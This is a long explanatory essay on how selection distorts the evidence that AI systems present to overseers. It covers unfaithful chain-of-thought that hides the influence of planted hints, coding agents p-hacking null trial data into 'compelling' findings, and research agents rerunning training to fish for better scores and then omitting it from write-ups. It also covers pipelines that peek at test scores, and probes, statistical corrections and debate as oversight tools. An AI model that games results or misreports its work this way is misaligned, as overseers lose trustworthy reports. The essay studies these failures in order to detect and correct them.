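In *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers repeated the tests on reasoning models, which write a long stretch of thinking before a shorter set of steps and an answer. They compared five ordinary models with five reasoning models, again on six tasks each:

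| Structure | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | 20% | 3% |
| Mixture | 23% | 30% |
| Neither link | 27% | 3% |

The type of training seems to matter more than the extra thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, showed a causal chain on five of the six tasks. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output showed one on only three, the same number as one of the ordinary models.

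These percentages are rough because each label depends on whether an effect passes a test of statistical significance. DeepSeek-R1's addition is labelled a mixture because a wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The two papers also disagree about GPT-4 on school word problems. The first found a causal chain, but the second found neither link. In the second paper, randomising the steps lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

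### When the answer depends on the steps

The clearest evidence that written reasoning can change an answer comes from arithmetic that a model cannot do without it. In the 2025 tests, randomising GPT-4's steps lowered its accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0%, but on nine-digit addition only from 99.8% to 99.4%. GPT-4 apparently needed to write down intermediate results to multiply, but not to add. The two tasks differ in more than difficulty, so this is not a controlled test of difficulty.

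Reasoning also helps most on problems where intermediate results should be useful. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) compared direct answers with answers after reasoning in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On algebra problems, direct answers were correct 22–29% of the time, and reasoning raised accuracy by 13 to 28 percentage points. On a set of common-sense questions, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 14.

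It can be hard to tell which part of a model's written reasoning its answer depends on. When Fu and colleagues randomised DeepSeek-R1's final steps, its accuracy on multiplication fell from 99.0% to 65.2%, but randomising the longer thinking before those steps had almost no effect. The thinking may still have mattered, because they changed only one part at a time and the model could copy a result from the other.

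An answer can depend on the reasoning even if the model favoured that answer from the start. Suppose a model leans towards option B as soon as it reads a question, writes an argument for B, and then copies the argument's conclusion. Scrambling the argument would change the answer, so the test would show a causal chain, but it would not show that the early preference led to the argument. To detect this kind of motivated reasoning, researchers need to influence or measure the preference before the model starts to write.

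### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One way to influence the preference is to plant a hint in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that when a biased prompt pushed models towards an answer, they could justify it without mentioning the bias. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that in later work, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also often failed to mention misleading hints. It also cites a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models rationalised contradictory answers even when the prompt contained no hint.

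Mirtaheri and Belkin ran their own hint experiments on three models with four to eight billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with no hint, and then with a hint pointing to each of the options in turn. There were three kinds of hint:

- a statement that an expert had indicated the answer
- an earlier reply, written as if by the model itself, that gave the answer
- a metadata tag that marked an option as correct.

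A response counted as "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, "aligned" if it chose that option either way, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. The model rarely switched to a third option, so it is unlikely that most of the motivated responses were random reactions to a change in the prompt.

Models gave motivated responses most often when the hint was a supposed earlier reply and least often when it was a metadata tag. They resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them much more readily on common-sense questions. This fits the results of Wan and colleagues, who found that written steps helped most on algebra. A model can check a hint against a calculation, but a common-sense question often leaves room to argue for more than one option.

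Following a hint can be rational, because an expert's opinion is evidence. The problem is a lack of faithfulness, which is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. If the expert's opinion changed the model's answer but the written reasoning covers only the merits of the options, the reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer, just as the shoppers left out the position of the stockings.

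### Predicting the switch before the model writes

Readers often cannot tell a motivated response from an aligned one by the reasoning text alone, since both end at the hinted option. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded responses whose reasoning contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

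Each probe was measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing gives 50%. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes reached 65–82% at separating motivated responses from all others. At the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that had read the hint, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes reading activity at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though by a smaller margin in Llama than in the other two models.

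This is good evidence that something present before the reasoning helps determine where it will end, but weaker evidence that the model has already chosen its answer. A probe might instead detect that the model is unsure and therefore easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they do not yet know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the motivated responses. An AUC of 75% would also mean that the probe ranks one pair in four in the wrong order.

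A stronger monitor than GPT-5 nano might notice more, so the comparison does not show that reading the reasoning is futile. The probes were also trained on examples with known outcomes, which researchers could obtain only by running every question with and without a hint.

Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had named. In one test on Qwen3-8B with the expert hint, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the probes could also recover the hint when the model had not followed it, so recovering the hint does not show that the hint affected the answer.

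### Stronger preferences, shorter arguments

Wan and colleagues looked for confirmation bias without planting a hint. People with this bias seek and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. The researchers treated the probabilities that a model gave to the options when answering directly as its prior belief, B. For a question Q, reasoning R and answer A, they then divided the process into two stages:

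P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B).

The belief can affect which reasoning the model writes, and also how the model uses that reasoning to answer. To measure the strength of the belief across n options, Wan and colleagues used normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q).

H is 1 if every option is equally likely, and 0 if the model is certain of one. For a question with five options, a model that gives 96% to one and 1% to each of the others has an H of about 0.14.

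The researchers looked most closely at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's belief before reasoning was stronger, it wrote shorter reasoning, with more explanation of the answer the reasoning supported and fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. The reasoning also led more often to the answer the model would have given directly. The researchers determined which answer the reasoning supported by a majority vote among four more advanced models. When Mistral was confidently wrong at first, reasoning seldom corrected it.

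The second stage was also unreliable. Mistral sometimes chose another option even when its reasoning supported the right one, especially when its prior belief was weak.

Wan and colleagues call the pattern strong evidence of confirmation bias, but there are other explanations. Easy questions tend to produce both strong beliefs and short arguments, since there may be little to say about the wrong options. Confident errors are harder to explain this way, but a single false belief in the model's memory could produce both the wrong direct answer and the wrong reasoning, even if the model has no tendency to ignore contrary evidence. The correlations also come from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy. Averaging removes noise, so the link for individual questions is probably weaker.

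A comparison by Wan and colleagues partly addresses the role of memory. They tested each model on questions that depend on unstated facts, with and without those facts in the prompt. If selective recall was limiting the benefit of reasoning, supplying the facts should have increased that benefit. With the facts supplied, the gain in accuracy from reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo.

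### Selection or invention?

Some motivated reasoning is a form of selection, like the selection of documents and words. Imagine 20 points in favour of an answer and 20 against, with half of each group strong and half weak. A model that favours the answer writes down the ten strong points in favour and the ten weak points against. Every point is genuine, but all the written points in favour are strong and all those against are weak, although strength and side were unrelated among the original 40. Whether a point appears in the text depends on both its strength and its side, so its appearance is a collider. A quota for each side, like the one for retrieved documents, would not help, because the text already includes ten points from each.

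Measuring this effect in a real chain of thought would require a list of the points the model could have written, which doesn't exist. The nearest substitute may be the arguments the same model writes when hints point it towards different options. Mirtaheri and Belkin generated texts of this kind, but used them to study hints and internal activity, not to compare which points each argument included.

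A language model can still read the whole question when it answers, unlike the predictor in a select-then-predict classifier. It can therefore disregard its own steps, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on addition problems. So an unbalanced argument may mislead a reader who sees only the argument more than it misleads the model.

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement*, describe reasoning as selection in a different sense. They treat the logical rules of a task as a filter on possible solutions. For example, the squares of a Sudoku grid filled at random are independent, but among grids that obey the rules, a 5 in one square excludes a 5 from the rest of its row. A method built on this idea improved performance by more than 10% on Sudoku and maze tasks with an eighth as many parameters as recent alternatives. The dependence between squares is a real feature of the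 puzzle that a model has to learn, not an error introduced by selection.

Selection cannot account for reasons that a model makes up. GPT-4 made up the wrong digits when it wrote an incorrect calculation followed by the correct sum. The distinction between selecting and making up reasons also applies to the human experiments. A participant who cited the dark hair of the woman in the photograph had selected a real feature to justify a choice that the experimenter had supplied. A shopper who claimed that one of four identical pairs of stockings had a finer weave would have been describing a difference that did not exist.

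The distinction affects which remedies can work. Sackett's hospital patients all belonged to the wider population, so weighting could restore the original proportions. An invented step doesn't belong to any pool of true considerations, so its proper weight is zero, but someone has to discover that it is false before giving it that weight. Adding the considerations that the model left out would not remove it. Checking every step for truth would catch the invention, but would pass all 20 points in the one-sided argument.

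## What happens when only the successful attempts are kept or reported?

A selection step can also apply to whole attempts. A system may write 100 solutions and keep those with the right answer, or run 20 experiments and report the best one. An attempt can succeed because the method was good or because of luck, so success is a collider:

merit → success ← luck.

When a poor method succeeds, luck must have helped, but an overseer who sees only successes cannot tell how much luck contributed to each one.

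### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Suppose a model writes 100 chains of thought for problems with known answers. Sixty are sound, and 90% of those reach the right answer. The other 40 are unsound, but 30% of those still reach it by luck, for example because two errors cancel out.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 54 | 6 |
| Unsound reasoning | 12 | 28 |

A filter that keeps only traces with right answers keeps 66, of which 12 (18%) are unsound. That is down from 40% before filtering, but the improvement depends heavily on how hard the problems are. If they were so hard that only 10 of the 100 traces were sound, the same success rates would leave 9 sound traces and 27 unsound ones, so three quarters of the kept traces would be unsound.

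Developers use this filter to produce training data. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the standard method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples several traces for each problem, discards those with wrong answers and trains a model on the rest. The model is therefore also trained to imitate any flawed reasoning that reached a right answer.

Keeping only correct attempts also changes the mix of problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), only 421 of about 1,000 traces had correct answers, and the filter mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems. A model trained on all the traces learned to reason for longer on harder problems, while a model trained only on the correct ones largely did not. The unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, which may account for part of the difference.

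*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) measured how often right answers rest on flawed reasoning, using models trained with rewards for correct answers. The models gave 117 correct answers to 146 olympiad problems, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers, a much lower share than in the example above. However, the checkers also counted incomplete arguments as failures, and an incomplete argument can reach the right answer without luck. Newer models may also do better.

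One remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) adds a second filter that uses another language model to remove traces with invented or spurious steps. If such a judge rejected 80% of the unsound traces in the example and 5% of the sound ones, about 54 traces would remain. Only two or three of them would be unsound, but their flaws would be the hardest for the judge to detect.

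In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding only the final answer produced about as few wrong answers as supervising each step, and required less labelling. But to get correct steps, they needed feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with right answers, they reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

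*STaR* (2022), an early method of this type, also used problems the model got wrong. It gave the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on the result, which comes close to teaching post-hoc rationalization. The paper acknowledged that yes-or-no questions produce many poor explanations, because a guess is often right, and called filtering them out an open problem. If unsound traces in the example were right half the time, 20 of the 74 kept traces (27%) would be unsound.

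### Findings from useless ideas

In most experiments, researchers have no known answer to check their result against. Instead, they calculate a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if what they are testing had no effect. They usually call the result significant if the p-value is below 5%.

Suppose an agent tests 20 useless ideas in independent experiments, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 useless ideas, the chance is over 99%.

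The winner's curse is a related effect, in which the best of many scores tends to overstate the quality of the thing being scored. Suppose ten models can each answer 70% of a certain kind of question, and a tester gives each one 200 such questions. A model's score will typically differ from 70% by about 3 percentage points through chance alone, and the best of the ten scores will average about 75%.

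Real differences in quality make the effect smaller but don't remove it. If quality and luck both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, then

expected quality of the winner = average + [σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)] × (winning score − average).

When the two standard deviations are equal, on average half of the winner's lead is luck and will disappear in a new test. Choosing the model with the highest score is still sensible, as long as no one expects it to score as well again.

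*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) examines the same problem in the search for profitable trading strategies. The strength of each result is its z-score, the distance from zero in standard errors. A single useless strategy has a 5% chance of a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction. The largest z-score among K independent useless strategies, ignoring sign, averages roughly √(2 ln 2K), which is 3.3 when K is 100. The exact average for 100 strategies is about 2.7, which would still look like strong evidence.

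Similar strategies count for less. If the 100 strategies were ten groups of ten identical copies, the effective number would be ten. The inflation disappears when the researcher tests the winning strategy on later market data that wasn't used to choose it. Nikolopoulos also recommends running the entire procedure on artificial data that contains nothing to predict. The procedure is faulty if it still shows success on later data.

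### Choosing features before testing them

Test data are fresh only if no earlier step has used them. In cross-validation, a researcher divides a dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. The result is misleading if the researcher first used the whole dataset to choose the model's features.

Suppose a dataset has 50 patients and 5,000 yes-or-no features, each set by a coin toss. A typical feature matches the patients' diagnoses in about 25 cases, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 5,000 matches in 37 or more. If a researcher picks that feature and then cross-validates a model that predicts disease whenever the feature is "yes", the average accuracy will be at least 74%, because the test parts together contain the same 50 patients used to pick the feature. On new patients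 the accuracy will be 50%. In five-part cross-validation, the correct procedure is to choose the feature again in each round, using only the 40 training patients. The average accuracy on the other ten is then 50%.

Ambroise and McLachlan gave the classic demonstration of this selection bias in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (2002). They re-examined two published datasets in which a few genes had seemed to classify tissue samples without error. When they chose the genes again within each round of cross-validation, the error was no longer zero.

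### Coding agents asked for a compelling finding

AI agents can now try hundreds of analyses in the time a person would need for a few. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested what such agents report from 100 simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. The researchers asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression.

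| Agent | Reports with a significant main result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time, so at least three of the agents must have searched more widely. Sol, Sonnet and Opus typically reported running more than 300 tests.

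When Gunsilius and colleagues applied Luna's chosen analyses to new simulated data, only 4.1–5.9% of the results were significant, close to the 5% expected from a valid test. Each analysis was therefore valid by itself, and the false findings came from choosing among many analyses.

The prompt encouraged a search, so these rates don't show what agents do when someone asks a neutral question. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes another study in which the prompt's wording mattered. Agents refused direct requests for significant results on the grounds that complying would be scientific misconduct, but they searched systematically for such results when the prompt presented the search as a way to report uncertainty.

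Findings about particular agents can also go out of date quickly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different political personas and the same data on immigration and support for welfare. The agents explored different analyses and tended to reach conclusions that suited their personas. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Luna still reported false findings in the employment trials.

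### Rerunning the agent to measure its selection

Inverse-probability weighting needs an estimate of each case's chance of selection. For an agent, researchers can get one by resetting it and seeing what it chooses from slightly different data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct a reported p-value:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with p-value p.
2. The researchers draw many smaller samples from the dataset and run the same analysis on each. A sample is favourable if its p-value is no higher than p.
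3. They reset the agent and let it start again on samples of both kinds. They record how often it chooses the original analysis on favourable samples (a₁) and on the others (a₀).
4. They calculate the corrected value:

corrected p = p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀].

The correction leaves the p-value unchanged if the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favourable samples and on other samples. In one test, Luna analysed data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants and reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected p-value is 0.043.

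In the simulated employment trials, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. In data from three published studies, where the treatment had been made up or randomly reassigned, it reduced the rate from 97.1% to 5.9%.

The correction took up to 640 reruns per simulated dataset, and it misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the test chosen in advance. In 19 of the 99 usable trials without an effect, Luna never chose its original analysis again, so there was no estimate to report. The method also assumes that the agent selects similarly from small and large samples, and it cannot account for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results.

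A simpler approach is to ask the agent to adjust for the number of tests it ran. Agents often did this unprompted, but the p-value they returned as their main result never included the adjustment. Sol's counts ranged from 12 to 1,252 tests on versions of the restaurant data with no real effect, so the size of its adjustment would depend on which tests it happened to run. The count also leaves out analyses that the agent would have tried if the data had looked different.

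Traditional preregistration fixes the analysis before anyone collects the data, to keep researchers from adjusting it until they like the result. This is difficult in studies that use a language model as a research instrument, because researchers can keep rerunning an available model until they get a result they like. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis before the model they will run it on exists.

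### Omission and misstatement

Selective reporting and misstatement need different checks because a selectively reported number can be true. Rerunning the same code on the same data will expose a misstated number, but it will reproduce a selectively reported one exactly. Testing the result on fresh data or examining the unreported attempts can reveal the selection.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clear case of omission. The research group Epoch AI, where Owen and Bye work, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. When the agents made little progress, both reran nearly identical training runs. This made a high score more likely by chance without improving the method, an example of the winner's curse.

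The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention them in its own. After excluding the effect of the reruns and allowing for slower training, Owen and Bye credited Sol's method with 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

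Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, but contained nothing directly untrue. They could not tell whether the agents had cheated intentionally or were confused. The test covered a single research problem, so it is weak evidence of how common such omissions are.

An agent can also report representative numbers and draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told Claude Code to select results that supported a hypothesis about immigration and welfare. Its estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. An overseer could detect this by applying one fixed standard of support to the reported estimates, without seeing any unreported attempts.

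People who write about AI agents can introduce the same bias. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

### What logs add to the finished paper

A finished paper sometimes contains signs that its results were selected, though a well-written one may not. R&D World reports that a reviewer who rejected an agent-written paper thought its results were clearly due to "post hoc choices".

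*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Both systems use an internal scoring step to choose which experiment to pursue or report. This step has access to results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to set aside until the final evaluation.

The team collected five experiments from each of 20 projects, all with the same ranking on training, validation and test data. The team then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices.

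| System and choice | Original scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst in training | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best in training | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst in training | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore used test results to choose experiments, so their reported scores are exposed to the winner's curse. The experiment does not show how large the resulting error would be, because real test scores rarely contradict training scores so completely. Both systems are also old by current standards.

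Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect this kind of selection in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only a project's paper, little better than guessing, and 70% of the time when also given the code and the logs of all the experiments. With the code and logs, it caught 67% of the affected projects, up from 32%, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones in both cases.

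These error rates would matter more if the fault were less common. If one project in ten had the fault, the model with full access would flag about 31 of every 100 projects, and only about seven of those would have it. A flag would therefore be a reason to look at the logs more closely or to repeat the experiment on fresh data. Checking the logs also can't uncover attempts the system never recorded.

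## What should an overseer conclude from evidence that the model selected?

Sometimes an overseer has only the evidence the model selected, because the logs are incomplete or rerunning the agent would cost too much. That evidence can still be useful if the overseer considers both that it is true and that this particular model chose to show it.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes this precise. Suppose a system is either good or poor. Then

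new odds on "good" = old odds × P(display | good, selection rule) / P(display | poor, selection rule).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the display should not change the overseer's opinion, even if everything the display contains is accurate.

### Three passes out of ten tests

Suppose a good system passes each test with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.5, independently of its other results. An overseer sees three passes. If someone chose those three tests at random, the likelihood ratio is

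0.9³ / 0.5³ = 0.729 / 0.125 = 5.8.

An overseer who began with even odds should now be 85% confident that the system is good.

Now suppose the system runs ten tests and shows three passes whenever it has at least three. A good system almost always does, and a poor one does 94.5% of the time, so the ratio is 1/0.945, or about 1.06, and the overseer's confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%. If the system had run 20 tests, the same three passes would be almost no evidence.

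The overseer can do better by asking for more passes from the same ten tests. Seven passes would give a ratio of 5.7, about the same as three passes on randomly chosen tests, and nine would give a ratio of 69. If the system could not produce nine, that would be evidence that it is poor, since 26% of good systems and 99% of poor ones would fall short.

### Why the selection rule matters

The Monty Hall problem, named after a game-show host, works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 3. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, points out that the right choice depends on how the host decides which door to open:

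| Host's rule | Chance the prize is behind door 1 | Chance it is behind door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always open an empty door that the contestant did not pick | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Always open door 2, whatever is behind it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Open a door only if the contestant picked the prize | 1 | 0 |

The contestant sees the same empty room under all three rules. Under the first rule, a host who knows that the prize is behind door 3 has to open door 2. If the prize is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and picks door 2 half the time. The host is therefore twice as likely to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3 as if it is behind door 1.

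Yudkowsky also describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with the two biases equally likely. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker chose those flips in advance, the report favours the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker's rule is to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three, the report favours the heads-biased coin by only 1.4 to 1.

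### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied how a buyer should interpret what a seller leaves out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a seller who knows several facts about a product. The seller can hide any of them but cannot lie, and earns more when the buyer buys more. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can detect concealment and reasons correctly about the seller's motives, the seller will disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

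Suppose products have grades from 1 to 10, all equally common, and every seller can prove their product's grade. If buyers assumed that a seller who stayed silent had an average product, with a grade of 5.5, sellers with grades of 6 or more would disclose them. Silence would then come only from sellers with grades 1 to 5, which average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would disclose as well. This continues until buyers take silence to mean a grade of 1.

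Milgrom's own proof is shorter. Every seller can disclose everything, so no seller accepts a lower estimate than full disclosure would bring. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so they can overestimate some sellers only if they underestimate others. No seller can therefore gain by hiding anything.

The argument fails if a seller might have no proof to disclose. Suppose half the sellers have no proof of their grade, and buyers cannot tell which ones. Disclosure then stops at grade 5. Sellers with proof of a grade of 5 or more disclose it, and those with proof of a lower grade stay silent. Buyers estimate a silent seller's grade at about 4.6, which is too high for every seller who is hiding a grade. An overseer is in the same position as these buyers when a developer reports no results for a test it may never have run.

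Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to examine only k of the seller's N facts. The seller shows the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. If a system shows its three best scores out of ten, and they are 95, 93 and 90, the overseer can infer that the other seven are at most 90. When tests are pass-or-fail, as in the earlier example, the overseer can infer almost nothing from three passes, because each hidden result could be either a pass or a fail.

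Assuming that missing evidence is unfavorable also requires a selector that would have shown favorable evidence if it had any. A salesperson would do so, but a retriever that leaves out documents because they are long would not. An overseer who assumed the worst about every document the retriever left out would be too suspicious, and might still overlook its bias against long documents.

### When the overseer does not know the filter

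In practice, an overseer rarely knows the selection rule for certain. Suppose it is equally likely that someone chose the three tests at random and that the system picked three passes from ten tests. The likelihood ratio is then

(½ × 0.729 + ½ × 1.000) / (½ × 0.125 + ½ × 0.945) = 1.6.

This is much closer to 1.06 than to 5.8 because cherry-picking from ten tests produces three passes far more often than random choice does. A perfect display from an unknown selector is therefore partly evidence about how the selector chose. If the overseer also began with even odds that the system is good, seeing three passes raises the probability of cherry-picking from 50% to 69%.

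*Filtered Evidence*, a topic page for an online forum, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. It lists Demski's post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), which argues that ideal updating on such evidence can be impossible even in principle. Roughly, to update perfectly on the fact that a speaker said something, a listener must know why the speaker said it, and in the worst case this means predicting everything the speaker will ever say.

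A reply, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, offers a more practical example. Two camps of news sources each try to persuade a reader who does not know how reliable any particular source is. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable. The reader cannot judge the facts without knowing which sources to trust, but needs the facts to judge the sources. An overseer has the same problem when a model supplies both the evidence for a conclusion and the reasons for trusting that evidence. To solve it, the overseer needs some outside information, such as a few cases in which the overseer knows the right answer.

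An overseer still shouldn't ignore selected evidence altogether. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" could become an excuse for dismissing anything unwelcome. Someone who already knows the best arguments on both sides has no reason to assume that a one-sided speaker is hiding new ones. The risk of being misled is greatest for someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from only one side, as an overseer often is.

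### One adviser or two

Yudkowsky suggests that hearing two opposed advocates is almost as good as hearing one curious investigator, at least when there are only two possible answers. Courts rely on a similar idea, since one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI through this kind of debate. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person or weaker model chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time.

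Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with 19 people who acted as both advisers and judges. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. They saw only the advisers' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine, so an adviser could choose misleading quotations but could not forge them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

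Debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for consultancies, so seeing more of the text cannot explain why judges did better with debates. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Two-sided selection also left things out, and in 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had not made good use of important evidence.

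The judges had no strong opinions about these fictional stories. The researchers added consultancy partway through the study, with somewhat different participants. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers (78%, against 80% for consultancy). GPT-4 quoted evidence that was less useful and was bad at defending wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and got better results from AI advisers. For each argument, a language model wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, which uses a lone adviser. Language-model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time, respectively. Picking from more drafts made a lone adviser more persuasive but the judge less accurate, because it strengthened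 the case for wrong answers more than for right ones. In debates, more persuasive advisers made the judge more accurate.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Later experiments used real-world questions on which judges might already hold a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

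That small change conceals two large ones. Combining the groups that Rahman and colleagues report separately gives these results for the single adviser:

| What the adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A lone adviser moved judges about as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth. The judges responded to the arguments but were poor at telling which advisers had left out the better case.

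In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 advise human judges on little-known scientific topics. Each person judged one session, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with one adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

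| Experiment | Judges | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 49% | 58% |

In these comparisons, human judges did about ten points better with debate, although the tasks and advisers differed a lot. Carro and colleagues got less consistent results from language models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

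Carro and colleagues also improved accuracy, to 62.5%, by taking a majority vote of several human judges after the debate. Letting the judges discuss the case with each other did not improve it further.

An overseer could also keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Across the debate and group sessions, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident, and the rest were right about 56% of the time. An overseer who used this filter would need another way to settle most cases, and should not quote 75% as the accuracy of debate in general.

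### What a second adviser cannot fix

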